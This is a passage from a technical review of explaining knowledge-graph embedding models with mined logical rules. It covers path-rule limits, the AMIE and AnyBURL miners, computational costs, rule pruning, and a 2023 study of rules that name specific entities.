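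A walk that may step backwards and revisit entities can separate these two graphs. The sequence trainedAt, worksFor⁻¹, trainedAt, inCountry goes from a person to the hospital where they trained, to someone who works there, to the hospital where that employee trained, and on to its country. In graph 1 it runs from Eva to North, back to Eva, to North again and then to Portugal. In graph 2 it gets stuck at North, where nobody works. With four steps, the sequence is even within XKE's limit on length. Written as a rule, it is

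trainedAt(x, z) ∧ worksFor(w, z) ∧ trainedAt(w, v) ∧ inCountry(v, y) ⇒ licensedIn(x, y).

The test works in graph 1 because w can be Eva herself, but the rule does not require this. In graph 4 the same walk runs from Eva through North, Flo and South to Portugal, so the rule fires even though Eva does not work where she trained. A real hospital with hundreds of employees will usually have at least one who trained in the country, so the rule will fire for almost everyone who trained at that hospital.

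No other walk can separate graph 3 from graph 4. In both, every doctor trained at one hospital and works for one, and every hospital trained one doctor, employs one and is in Portugal. Each step therefore has the same number of outcomes in both graphs, so any sequence of relations, forwards or backwards and of any length, leads from Eva to Portugal equally often. Only a rule that uses the same x and the same z in two conditions can express the difference, and miners with graph-shaped rules can search for such a rule.

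How much this lowers measured fidelity depends on the data. If 95 of 100 doctors who trained and work in a country work at the hospital where they trained, a surrogate that accepts everyone with both paths agrees with the predictor on 95 of the 100. Its explanation would still be wrong about what the predictor requires, and a test on ordinary data would show little sign of the error.

### Names, branches and conditions on one entity

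Paths also cannot name entities. The closest path rule to bornIn(x, London) ⇒ speaks(x, English) goes through other people born in the same city:

bornIn(x, z) ∧ bornIn(v, z) ∧ speaks(v, y) ⇒ speaks(x, y).

On the small graph, it correctly predicts that Dev speaks English, because Ben, who speaks English, was also born in London. It also predicts that Ana speaks English, because Carla, who speaks English, was also born in Lisbon. The path in the explanation about Stewart (gender, gender⁻¹, religion) is a substitute of the same kind. It cannot specify a particular gender, so it supports almost any religion for almost anyone.

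A path cannot impose a side condition on an entity that it passes through. Suppose that training counts towards a licence only if some professional body has accredited the hospital:

trainedAt(x, z) ∧ accreditedBy(z, w) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ licensedIn(x, y).

The condition accreditedBy(z, w) branches off the chain at z, so the rule is tree-like. A walk could go from the hospital to the accrediting body and back, but it might return to a different hospital. If the body also accredits hospitals in Spain, a path rule based on this walk would predict a licence for Spain for everyone who trained at an accredited hospital in Portugal.

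Conditions on x alone cause a similar problem. A predictor might accept a licence only for people who have passed some examination, but a path that starts with passedExam(x, w) has to continue from the examination to y, and there may be no connection. *Faithfully Explaining Predictions of Knowledge Embeddings* (Polleti and Cozman, 2019) drops the requirement that paths end at y. Its one-sided features start at x and record which entity the path reaches, so they can also refer to specific entities. To find the value of "spouse, gender" for Dom Pedro II, the program uses the embedding model to predict his most likely spouse, Teresa, and then her most likely gender. The model always returns a top answer, so these features always have a value, unlike XKE's paths, which can be missing.

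The method explains one prediction at a time. It samples 5,000 points around the entity's vector, computes the features of each, and fits a logistic regression to the model's top answers, giving nearby points more weight. In the experiments each path had only one relation. When the method was used to explain why TransE gives Judaism as Jesus's religion, the regression had positive weights for Jewish ethnicity (1.03), the profession of rabbi (0.82) and Israeli nationality (0.73). It also had a weight of −0.92 for Puerto Rican nationality, which counted in favour of his being a Christian. Polleti and Cozman criticized XKE for low fidelity but judged their own explanations by inspection and reported no fidelity figure. *LinkLogic* (2024) later extended their approach to longer paths, replaced the yes/no features with continuous scores from the model, and did not allow negative weights, to make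 the explanations easier to interpret.

### Which path rules an embedding can represent

Conversely, a surrogate can list path rules that the embedding model cannot represent, or can represent only together with other rules that the list omits. *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (Pavlovic, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2025) examines which sets of path rules different models can represent. It treats each relation as a region in space. The model accepts a fact if the subject's and object's vectors, joined end to end, lie in the relation's region. The regions capture a rule if all vectors that satisfy its body also satisfy its head, including vectors that belong to no entity. They capture a set of rules faithfully if they capture every rule in the set and force only conclusions that follow from it.

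TransE fails this test because addition ignores order. Suppose that its vector for hasMotherInLaw is the sum of those for hasSpouse and hasMother, so that it captures

hasSpouse(x, z) ∧ hasMother(z, y) ⇒ hasMotherInLaw(x, y).

It then also captures the rule with the two conditions swapped, by which the husband of Ana's mother is Ana's mother-in-law. A surrogate trained on randomly corrupted facts could easily list the sensible rule and miss this absurd one, because a random replacement for the mother-in-law would rarely be Ana's father. Trained vectors satisfy such equations only roughly, so the effect in a real model may be weaker. RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, has the same limitation.

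Bilinear models have trouble even with one-condition rules. Pavlovic and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert that DistMult and its relatives cannot faithfully capture hierarchies of relations, in which one relation implies another. In DistMult, if entity vectors may have any length and no relation holds for every pair or for none, professorAt can imply affiliatedWith for all possible entity vectors only if one relation's vector is a positive multiple of the other's. If studentAt implies affiliatedWith too, all three vectors point in the same direction, and the relations differ only in how high a score they require. So either every professor is a student or every student is a professor.

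Region-based models do only slightly better. BoxE, which uses boxes, cannot capture path rules. Parallelograms and octagons can capture individual path rules, but can capture sets of them only under restrictive conditions. The known guarantee for octagons holds only if no relation appears twice in any non-trivial rule that follows from the set. This excludes parentOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) ⇒ grandparentOf(x, y), which uses parentOf twice. Arbitrary convex regions can faithfully capture any set of path rules, but learning them in a high-dimensional space is not feasible.

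Pavlovic and colleagues trace these limits to the way the models compare vectors, matching the first number of one with the first number of the other, and so on. Their own model, RESHUFFLE, compares numbers in different positions. For example, let hasSpouse(s, o) require s[2] ≤ o[3], let hasMother(s, o) require s[3] ≤ o[1], and let hasMotherInLaw(s, o) require s[2] ≤ o[1]. If x has spouse z and z has mother y, then

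x[2] ≤ z[3] ≤ y[1],

and the mother-in-law fact follows. In the opposite order, the two conditions give x[3] ≤ z[1] and z[2] ≤ y[3]. These involve different positions of z, so they don't combine, and Ana's father is not her mother-in-law.

RESHUFFLE can faithfully capture every set of path rules that has no circular dependencies between relations. It can also capture some circular sets, for example those in which the last relation in each rule's body is never the head of a rule, as in ancestorOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) ⇒ ancestorOf(x, y). The construction fails for the single rule r₁(x, z) ∧ r₂(z, w) ∧ r₁(w, y) ⇒ r₂(x, y), because repeated use of the rule requires equal numbers of r₁ links before and after the original r₂ link, and the model would have to count them without limit. If the number of inference steps has a fixed bound, a suitable RESHUFFLE model exists for any set of path rules.

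These results concern what a model can represent, which it may not learn in training. In tests on graphs with unseen entities, RESHUFFLE outperformed the rule miner AnyBURL on all four datasets drawn from FB15k-237 but did worse on all four drawn from WN18RR.

RESHUFFLE can also express rules that path rules cannot. Suppose licensedIn requires two inequalities, one supplied by the path trainedAt, inCountry and the other by worksFor, inCountry. A person then needs both paths to get a licence. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that no set of path rules entails a rule of this form, and they exclude such cases when the model must match a given set of path rules exactly. The two paths can still run through different hospitals, because each inequality comes from a single chain of links. Graphs 3 and 4 contain the same chains from Eva to Portugal, so RESHUFFLE infers her licence in both graphs or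 in neither.

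## 2013 to 2026: rule miners for wider languages and what they cost

No set of path rules can require that a doctor trained and works at the same hospital, but since 2013 rule miners have been able to search for a rule that does. The two best-known miners, AMIE and AnyBURL, look for rules that predict missing facts in a graph, and their published tests measure the accuracy of those predictions. The tests therefore show how much computation a wider rule language requires and what miners can find with it, but not how well the rules would match the outputs of TransE or any other model.

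### AMIE: growing a rule atom by atom

AMIE, which Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues introduced in *AMIE*, starts from a head such as licensedIn(x, y) with an empty body. It keeps unfinished rules in a queue, takes them out one at a time, and extends each in every way that three operations allow:

- A dangling atom links something already in the rule to a new variable.
- An instantiated atom links something already in the rule to a named entity.
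- A closing atom links two variables that the rule already contains.

AMIE builds the hospital rule in three steps. The dangling atom trainedAt(x, z) introduces the hospital z, the closing atom worksFor(x, z) requires the same person to work there, and the closing atom inCountry(z, y) connects the hospital to the country. AMIE normally outputs a rule only if it is closed, meaning every variable occurs at least twice, counting the head. Because y occurs only once until the last step, AMIE keeps the unfinished rule in the queue without reporting it.

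Without pruning, the search would take too long. Support counts each correctly predicted pair (x, y) only once, so adding a condition can lower it but never raise it. AMIE can therefore discard any rule whose support falls below a threshold, along with every rule that extends it. This pruning would not work if support counted every way to fill in the variables, because adding hasFriend(x, w) would raise the count for anyone with several friends.

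Head coverage is a rule's support divided by the number of facts that the head relation has in the graph, and AMIE's default threshold is 1%. AMIE also outputs a longer rule only if its confidence is higher than that of the shorter rule it extends. In the voting example, adding livesIn(x, y) to citizenOf(x, y) raises the confidence from 0.5 to 1, so AMIE keeps the longer rule.

A percentage threshold on head coverage can exclude accurate rules that contain constants. Suppose a graph has 50,000 speaks facts, 400 of them about Danish. The rule livesIn(x, Denmark) ⇒ speaks(x, Danish) can then reach a head coverage of at most 0.8%, so AMIE's default threshold would exclude it even if it were always right.

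### AnyBURL: generalizing from sampled paths

AnyBURL, introduced by Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2019), works in the opposite direction, starting with a concrete path and replacing entities with variables. The loop Betz and colleagues describe runs as follows on the small graph of people and languages.

The program picks a fact, say speaks(Ben, English), and takes a random walk from one of its two entities. A walk from Ben through London and the UK may arrive at English, the other end of the fact. Replacing all the entities with variables then gives the birthplace rule. A walk of one step, from Ben to London, ends somewhere else and yields two rules that name entities:

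bornIn(x, London) ⇒ speaks(x, English)
bornIn(x, z) ⇒ speaks(x, English)

Under the second rule, anyone with a recorded birthplace speaks English, which in effect means that people tend to speak English. AnyBURL estimates the confidence of each new rule, stores the rule if the confidence is high enough, and keeps sampling until it reaches its time limit. A user can stop it at any time and use the rules found so far.

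Betz and colleagues give two reasons to keep rules about particular entities even when a general rule covers them. In their invented example, the general rule is "people speak the official language of the country they live in", and the specific rule is "people who live in Germany speak German". The graph may not record Germany's official language, in which case the general rule can't be applied to people who live there. The specific rule may also be more reliable. In the example, it has a confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the general rule.

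Every AnyBURL body is a single chain. It may lead from x to y, end at a named entity, or end at a variable that occurs nowhere else. There are also rules with an empty body, which answer the query speaks(Anna, ?) with English simply because English is the most common answer. The two miners therefore overlap without either containing the other:

| Rule | AMIE | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|
| bornIn(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, w) ∧ officialLang(w, y) ⇒ speaks(x, y) | yes | yes |
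| livesIn(x, France) ⇒ speaks(x, French) | yes | yes |
| actedIn(x, z) ⇒ profession(x, actor) | no, z occurs once | yes |
| citizenOf(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, y) ⇒ votesIn(x, y) | yes | no, not a chain |
| trainedAt(x, z) ∧ worksFor(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ licensedIn(x, y) | yes | no, not a chain |
| trainedAt(x, z) ∧ accreditedBy(z, w) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ licensedIn(x, y) | no, w occurs once | no, not a chain |

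The "no" entries for AMIE describe its normal behaviour. Galárraga and colleagues mention that it can also output rules that are not closed, with no extra running time, because it already generates them.

AnyBURL also requires different variables to stand for different entities, a convention called object identity. The small graph shows why. Take the rule that people speak the languages of others born in the same city:

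bornIn(x, z) ∧ bornIn(v, z) ∧ speaks(v, y) ⇒ speaks(x, y).

If v may be the same person as x, the rule "predicts" that Ana speaks Portuguese because Ana speaks Portuguese. It makes six predictions, three of which are in the graph, so its confidence is 0.5. All three correct predictions are circular in this way. Under object identity, only three predictions remain, none of them in the graph, and the confidence drops to 0. However, the convention also excludes some matches that are useful for explanation. The four-step walk distinguished the first two hospital graphs only because w could be Eva herself. Object identity forbids this, so AnyBURL's version of the rule would not fire in either graph.

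### Counting the candidates

FB15k-237 has 237 relations. A rule can use each of them forwards or backwards, which gives 474 possible links. For a single head relation, the number of possible chains from x to y, before any pruning, is:

| Length of body | Chains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 474² = 224,676 |
| 3 | 474³ = 106,496,424 |

With all 237 head relations, there are about 25 billion candidate rules of length three.

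When rules can name entities, the number of possible rules becomes very large at much shorter lengths. A single condition on x that names one of the 14,541 entities can take 474 × 14,541 = 6,892,434 forms, about 31 times the number of two-link chains. If the head also names an entity, as in livesIn(x, France) ⇒ speaks(x, French), the count is multiplied by 14,541 again, giving about 100 billion one-condition rules for each head relation.

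Nearly all of these candidates hold for nothing in the graph. A condition such as livesIn(x, France) holds for someone only if the graph contains a fact with that relation and that object. Each of the 272,115 training facts supports at most two such conditions, one naming its object and one naming its subject, so at most 544,230 of the 6.9 million can hold for anything. Both miners exploit this. Before adding an atom, AMIE queries the graph for the relations and entities that would keep the rule above the threshold. AnyBURL builds rules only from paths that exist in the graph.

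### Matching a body against the graph

To measure a rule's confidence, a miner also has to find out what the rule predicts, which takes little computation for a chain. Starting from Dev, for example, the program follows bornIn to {London}, inCountry to {UK}, and officialLang to {English}. At each step it keeps only the set of entities reached, not the routes to them, so it looks at each fact at most once per step. On FB15k-237, a chain of length three needs at most about 816,000 look-ups for one starting entity, however many routes there are.

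Trees are almost as easy, because a program can handle each branch separately. To check whether Eva trained at a hospital that some body has accredited, it collects all accredited hospitals once and intersects this set with the hospitals where Eva trained.

Sets of entities are no longer enough to match an arbitrary body, because the choice of entity for one variable can restrict the choices for several others. Map colouring, for example, can be expressed as matching a rule body. The graph contains three entities, red, green and blue, with a differsFrom fact for every ordered pair of different colours. The body has one variable for each country on the map and one atom differsFrom(u, v) for each shared border. It matches the graph exactly when three colours are enough for the map. Deciding this is NP-complete, and so is matching arbitrary bodies. A proposed match is easy to check, but all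 known methods of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the body.

Some graph-shaped rules still take little computation. For the hospital rule, the program only has to intersect two sets, the hospitals where Eva trained and those where she works. Rules with long bodies and many interlocking cycles are the difficult ones, and few people would want to read them.

Even rules that take little compute to find can make too many predictions. For example, a path that goes through "has gender" and back connects each person to everyone of the same gender. AnyBURL therefore estimates a rule's confidence by following its body at random many times and counting how often the graph contains the resulting head.

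### Exact search and sampling in practice

Galárraga and colleagues measured how much allowing constants in rules slows down mining. On a sample of YAGO2 with 47,000 facts, AMIE took 3.90 seconds without constants and 1.53 minutes with them, about 24 times as long. An older miner, WARMR, took 18 hours on the same sample without constants, and with unrestricted constants it had not finished after three days. On the full YAGO2, with 948,000 facts, AMIE took 3.62 minutes without constants.

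AMIE 3 (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020, *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3*) adds further pruning strategies and mines large graphs in minutes without approximating. Exact search still depends on strict limits. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) ran version 3.5.1 on Freebase graphs with up to 134 million facts, allowing at most two conditions per rule and requiring 10% head coverage and 10% confidence. The hospital rule has three conditions, so this search would have missed it even though AMIE's language includes it.

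Sampling replaces these limits with a risk of overlooking rules. Meilicke, Fink and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion*, quantify the risk for RuleN, an earlier path sampler from the same group at Mannheim. If a rule covers a share c of the head relation's facts and the program starts from k randomly chosen facts, it finds the rule with a probability of about

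1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

A rule with 1% coverage has a 63.4% chance of covering at least one of 100 randomly sampled starting facts. With 500 starting facts, that chance is over 99%, but a rule with 0.1% coverage still has only about a 39% chance.

The rules that sampling misses matter little for prediction. On FB15k, the older and easier version of FB15k-237, raising RuleN's sample size from 50 to 1,000 increased the number of path rules it found from 69,000 to 177,000 and the learning time from 19 minutes to 108. Hits@10, the share of queries for which the rules ranked the correct answer in the top ten, rose only from 85.3% to 86.2%. Rare rules may matter more for explanation, because a developer looking for strange behaviour in a model is often looking for a pattern that affects only a few facts.

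### Millions of rules, most of them dispensable

AnyBURL keeps finding rules for as long as it runs. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (October 2026), Eiter, Soldà and Xia ran it for an hour on several benchmarks to compare stopping early with running the full hour and discarding most of the rules. Their figures imply about 6.2 million rules for FB15k-237 and about 70,000 for WN18RR. Nations, a tiny graph with 14 countries and 1,592 training facts, produced roughly 31 million. Its 55 relations allow over a million chains of length three for each head, and with so few entities, a large share of those chains will match paths in the graph.

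The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on FB15k-237, counting only the first 100 answers to each query. The pruned sets contain the rules with the highest support.

| Rules kept | Stopped early | Pruned after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,338 | 0.177 | 0.200 |
| 17,527 | 0.146 | 0.245 |
| 34,102 | 0.174 | 0.273 |
| 1% (about 62,000) | | 0.295 |
| 10% (about 620,000) | | 0.324 |
| all (about 6.2 million) | | 0.332 |

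One percent of the rules is enough for 89% of the full MRR. The effect is more extreme on WN18RR, where the 64 rules with the highest support reach an MRR of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the whole set and only 0.131 for the first 64 or so rules that AnyBURL outputs. The advantage of pruning varies with the number of rules in different ways across datasets. On FB15k-237 it is larger at 17,527 and 34,102 rules than at 5,338, whereas on YAGO3-10 it is large at 2,742 rules (0.461 against 0.055) and almost none remains at 16,315. Pruning saves no mining time, since AnyBURL has to run for the full hour first.

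Results depend heavily on how the rules to keep are chosen. Keeping the 1% of rules with the highest confidence gives an MRR of only 0.106 on FB15k-237, and keeping the top 1% by PCA confidence gives 0.092. Eiter and colleagues explain that a rule can be almost always right and yet hardly ever apply. The top 1% by PCA confidence predict the correct answer at any rank for only 15.1% of the test queries, compared with 89.0% for the top 1% by support. When the rules chosen by PCA confidence do predict the correct answer, they rank it much higher than the rules chosen by support do. Anyone shortening a list of rules to explain a model faces the same choice between rules that are nearly always right and rules that apply to most of the model's predictions.

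### Generating graph-shaped rules

In *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the search altogether by using a neural network, GRiD, to generate rule bodies with branches and cycles.

Their example against chain rules is similar to that of the two hospitals. The chain worksAt(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y) ⇒ bornIn(x, y) may predict several birthplaces for Geoffrey Hinton, because he has worked in several places. Adding graduatedFrom(x, z) restricts the rule to places where he both studied and worked. But there are many more possible rules of this kind than chains. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the number of bodies with L conditions grows as |R|ᴸ for chains and as (L|R|)ᴸ for graph shapes, where |R| is the number of relations. The ratio is Lᴸ, which is 27 for three conditions and 3,125 for five.

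GRiD represents a body as a square grid with a row and a column for every variable. Each cell contains a relation or stays blank. In training, the program takes grids built from random walks, overwrites their cells at random until nothing of the original is left, and teaches the network to undo the damage. To write a rule for a chosen head relation, it fills a grid at random and lets the network clean it up step by step. A second phase of training rewards the network for rules with a high value of

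(coverage × confidence × PCA confidence)^(1/3),

where coverage is what AMIE calls head coverage. The product is close to zero if any one of the three is, so the network gains little from a precise rule that never applies.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rules on random splits of the benchmarks, so their scores are not comparable with those above. (AnyBURL scores 0.413 on FB15k-237 in their test and 0.332 in Eiter and colleagues'.) With the total number of rules held constant, the MRR was:

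| Dataset | Chains only | Graph shapes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.948 | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| WN18RR | 0.387 | 0.316 | 0.451 |

Graph-shaped rules are worse on their own because each extra condition makes them apply less often. They work best as a supplement, with a weight of about 0.1 to 0.2 in the combined score. On YAGO3-10, chains alone reached 0.496 and the complete system averaged 0.549. On FB15k-237, chains alone reached 0.418 and the complete system averaged 0.423, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

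Cheng and colleagues argue that graph-shaped rules help most where chains give ambiguous answers, as in FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10, and help little on WN18RR. Their own results don't fit this claim well, since WN18RR shows the largest gain of the four datasets. Even on FB15k-237, graph-shaped rules beat chains for only about 21% of relations and lose to them for about 69%.

The running time is moderate. The whole process took about an hour on FB15k-237 and two hours on YAGO3-10, mostly to collect training examples, after which GRiD writes 100 rules in about a second. Unlike AMIE, it cannot guarantee that it has found every rule above a threshold. It can also write odd ones. One published example infers that x is a citizen of y from

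isMarriedTo(x, z) ∧ isCitizenOf(z, w) ∧ dealsWith(z, y),

although dealsWith is a relation between trading countries, and z is somebody's spouse.

It is also unclear whether GRiD matches all its rules exactly. Cheng and colleagues break a graph-shaped body into chains, match each chain separately and keep the pairs that all the chains connect. This is exact for a rule such as "x and y share a capital and share an official language", where the two chains share only their endpoints. For the hospital rule, it depends on where the program cuts the body. If the program first combines trainedAt and worksFor and then follows inCountry, it checks that the hospital is the same. If it matches the two full chains from doctor to country and combines them only at the end, the rule checks no more than two separate paths would, and it predicts a licence for Eva, who trained at one hospital and works at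 another.

### The cost to the reader

AnyBURL finds 6.2 million rules on FB15k-237 in an hour. Reading them around the clock, at ten seconds each, would take about two years. With AMIE's stricter settings, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li found 6,320 rules on the same dataset, which would take two long days to read at that pace. They found 145,114 on a biomedical graph with only 51 relations.

Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, look for a small set of rules that work well together. For each training fact, their program records which of AnyBURL's rules predict it. It then fits a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution, to learn which rules tend to apply to the same facts, and ranks the rules by the probabilities the circuit gives them. Across eight datasets, this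 method cut the number of rules by 70 to 96% while keeping, on average, about 91% of the full sets' best performance.

On UMLS, a small graph of medical concepts, 1,000 rules achieved the same Hits@10 as the earlier 20,000, more than a third of which never fired in the test. The average number of rules behind an answer fell from 58.5 to 25.8 on UMLS, and from 15.9 to 1.7 on CoDEx-S, which is drawn from Wikidata. For a reader who wants to know why the system gave a particular answer, having fewer rules behind that answer helps more than having fewer rules in total.

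Patil and colleagues also report an average 31-fold improvement over AnyBURL with equally few rules, but the comparison favors their method. The average depends heavily on UMLS, where Hits@10 rose 214-fold; on six other datasets it rose between 1.4-fold and 17-fold. They also chose the baseline's rules by confidence, which Eiter and colleagues found to be a poor way to pick a small set. Ranking the rules by support, which needs no probabilistic circuit, would have been a harder test.

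A shorter list helps only if people understand the rules on it. In Rule2Text, language models translated AMIE's rules into English. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, translated the rule that accommodation of the type "luxury resort" has the price range "high end" as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." Three annotators with experience of logic rated 100 of the translations from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with a plain prompt, clarity averaged 4.35 for rules with one condition and 3.99 for rules with two, and correctness fell from 4.22 to 3.78. Clarity barely differed when Gemini was prompted to reason step by step, averaging 4.76 for rules with one condition and 4.68 for rules with two.

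These ratings measure how well a language model paraphrases a rule, which is only indirect evidence of how well people understand the rule, and they cover only rules with at most two conditions. Awkward relation names lowered the ratings about as much as an extra condition did. Some Freebase relation names join two long labels, and GPT-3.5's translations of rules containing them scored 3.91 for clarity, compared with 4.22 for rules with ordinary names. The annotators also rated the rules themselves on a scale from 1 (not logically sound) to 3. Rules with two conditions scored slightly higher than rules with one (2.62 against 2.50), which fits Fürnkranz's view that a longer rule can make more sense than a shorter one.

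## 2023: rules that name entities, mined over parts of the graph

AMIE has been able to mine rules with constants since 2013, but early attempts to explain embedding models rarely used such rules. Galárraga complained in 2023 that existing explanations were either one-condition rules, such as bornIn(x, y) ⇒ livesIn(x, y), or pure paths. Without constants, neither can express nationality(x, UK) ⇒ speaks(x, English), although link predictors presumably learn such associations. The complaint was slightly too broad, because Polleti and Cozman's 2019 features could name entities.

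Galárraga also objected that the earlier methods gave each rule a single weight for a whole relation, which assumes that the predictor follows the same logic everywhere. If the predictor handles footballers differently from politicians, one set of weights may fit neither group. The 2023 study therefore varied both the rule language and the part of the graph used to mine the rules.

### Two conditions, three scopes

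The study explained TransE and two bilinear models, ComplEx and HolE, on FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10. ComplEx uses nearly the same formula as DistMult but with complex numbers, so p(s, o) and p(o, s) can have different scores. For each shift k, HolE multiplies every number in the subject's vector by the number k places further along in the object's vector (wrapping around at the end), adds up the products and multiplies the sum by p[k].

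AMIE mined rules of up to three atoms, including the head, so a rule had at most two conditions. This limit excluded the birthplace rule, which has three. Galárraga did not try longer rules because mining them with constants would have taken too long.

The facts to label came from the benchmarks' test sets, along with corrupted versions of them. The surrogates trained on 70% of these facts, and the remaining 30% served to measure fidelity. For each relation, the program chose the facts in three ways:

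- The global scope uses all the labelled facts of the relation.
- The cluster scope joins the subject's vector to the object's, groups similar pairs together, and mines separate rules and weights for each group. Galárraga tried two to six clusters and kept the number that performed best.
- The per-instance scope uses only facts that share a subject or an object with the prediction to be explained. For speaks(Dev, English), these are facts about Dev's languages and about other speakers of English.

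### The gain on FB15k-237

The table gives the fidelity of the surrogates on FB15k-237, measured by ROC-AUC.

| Rules and scope | ComplEx | TransE | HolE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constants, global | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| No constants, clusters | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| No constants, per-instance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Constants, global | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Constants, clusters | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
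| Constants, per-instance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A global surrogate ranks an accepted fact above a rejected one about seven times in ten when its rules contain no constants, and more than nine times in ten when they do.

Constants also raised the global surrogates' MRR for subject queries such as speaks(?, English), from 0.08–0.13 to 0.22–0.31. For object queries, MRR was 0.97 or 0.98 both with and without constants. Scores that high are odd for surrogates that order accepted and rejected facts correctly only 70% of the time. A short list of candidates could explain them, because random guessing between two candidates already gives an MRR of 0.75. The paper does not state how many candidates the surrogates had to rank.

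Coverage grew too, and so did the number of rules. For TransE, AMIE found about 1,000 global rules without constants and 193,000 with them, and the regression gave 134,000 of the latter a weight other than zero. The figures for ComplEx show the separate effects of constants and clusters:

| Rules and scope | Rules | Relations explained | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constants, global | 730 | 18 | 0.71 |
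| No constants, clusters | 1,505 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Constants, global | 112,000 | 58 | 0.93 |
| Constants, clusters | 507,000 | 130 | 0.93 |

Clusters alone extended coverage slightly further than constants alone, and they only doubled the number of rules. Constants account for the rise in ROC-AUC. Using both still left 107 of the 237 relations unexplained.

### Averages over different relations

The ROC-AUC figures in the table appear to average over different sets of relations, because a relation for which AMIE finds no rules has no surrogate to evaluate. If so, 0.71 is an average over 18 relations and 0.93 is an average over 58, and part of the rise could come from the predictor being easier to imitate on the 40 new relations.

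Suppose that the original 18 are among the 58 and that every relation counts equally. If constants had changed nothing for the 18, perfect scores on the other 40 would still bring the average up to

(18 × 0.71 + 40 × 1) / 58 ≈ 0.91.

If every relation had the same number of held-out facts, the new relations would contain 69% of them, and the relations that already had rules would need to score at least 0.77 for the overall score to reach 0.93. That is an improvement of at least 0.06. But Galárraga weighted the scores by the number of held-out facts, so the improvement could even be zero. If the new relations contained 76% of these facts, perfect scores on them would account for the entire rise.

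The results for HolE are better evidence that constants help. Galárraga reports that HolE's coverage increased by a comparable amount. If it also went from about 18 relations to 58, then by the same calculation the average score on the original relations must have risen from 0.66 to at least 0.94. A gain that large is hard to attribute to a change in the mix of relations. Scores for the shared relations alone would show the size of the effect directly, but the paper gives only the averages.

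### Two benchmarks where little worked

On WN18RR and YAGO3-10, AMIE found no usable constant-free rules for any of the three predictors in any scope. Galárraga attributes this to the small number of relations, 11 and 37 respectively, which leaves fewer general patterns between relations. That can't be the whole reason, at least for WN18RR, because Cheng and colleagues' chains without constants predicted many missing facts on that graph, so it contains general patterns. Either the predictors had not learned these patterns, or AMIE did not find them in the verdicts with the settings used.

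Rules with constants did produce explanations on both benchmarks, with the following ROC-AUC:

| Dataset and scope | ComplEx | TransE | HolE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, global | 0.55 | 0.51 | (no rules) |
| WN18RR, clusters | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| WN18RR, per-instance | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| YAGO3-10, global | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| YAGO3-10, clusters | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| YAGO3-10, per-instance | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

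The global results on WN18RR are close to chance. The 0.00 for ComplEx on YAGO3-10 means the surrogates scored every accepted fact below every rejected one. This is so unlikely on a large sample that the figure must have been computed from very few facts. With only one accepted and one rejected fact, ranking the two in the wrong order is enough to produce 0.00.

Mining rules locally had mixed effects. On FB15k-237, narrower scopes lowered the ROC-AUC of constant-free rules, probably because, as Galárraga suggests, good general rules need diverse data. Narrower scopes hardly changed the ROC-AUC of rules with constants, but they improved subject rankings. Clusters raised TransE's MRR from 0.22 to 0.47, and the per-instance scope raised HolE's from 0.27 to 0.50. On YAGO3-10, subject rankings got worse. ComplEx's MRR fell from 0.94 to 0.39 with clusters and to 0.17 with per-instance rules. Galárraga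 concludes that constants and local scopes complement each other, which the evidence supports better for coverage than for fidelity.

Rules that explain an individual prediction are also rarely available. In the best case, HolE on FB15k-237, the program found them for 2,782 of roughly 20,000 facts, or about one in seven.

### What the rules look like

The paper prints some of the rules with the largest weights, including

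place_of_birth(x, Chicago) ⇒ nationality(x, USA) for TransE,
has_lived_in(x, Brooklyn) ⇒ nationality(x, USA) for ComplEx, and
profession(x, Author) ⇒ gender(x, M) for ComplEx.

All three are easy to read, and none has an equivalent in a language without constants.

Galárraga takes the rule about authors as a sign that embeddings reproduce biases in their training data, much of which came from Wikipedia. This is plausible, and the rule is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not establish a link between authorship and gender in the model. Suppose the model labels 800 out of 1,000 people as male, including 80 of the 100 authors. The rule then has a confidence of 0.8, which is also the share of all 1,000 people labelled male, so its lift is 1, meaning no association. An audit for bias should therefore compare authors with everyone else. In this example, the comparison would show that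 the model's skew towards men, though still worth knowing about, is no stronger for authors.

A rule of the same form can also be harmless. For example, on YAGO3-10, per-instance mining for TransE and ComplEx produced affiliation(x, Umeå IK) ⇒ gender(x, F), and Umeå IK is a women's football team.

Mining rules in local scopes produced different wordings of the same idea. For HolE's predictions about which sport a team plays, AMIE found a rule about athletes and their teams in one cluster and a rule about clubs at the 2010 World Cup in another. Under both rules, a team plays the sport its members play.

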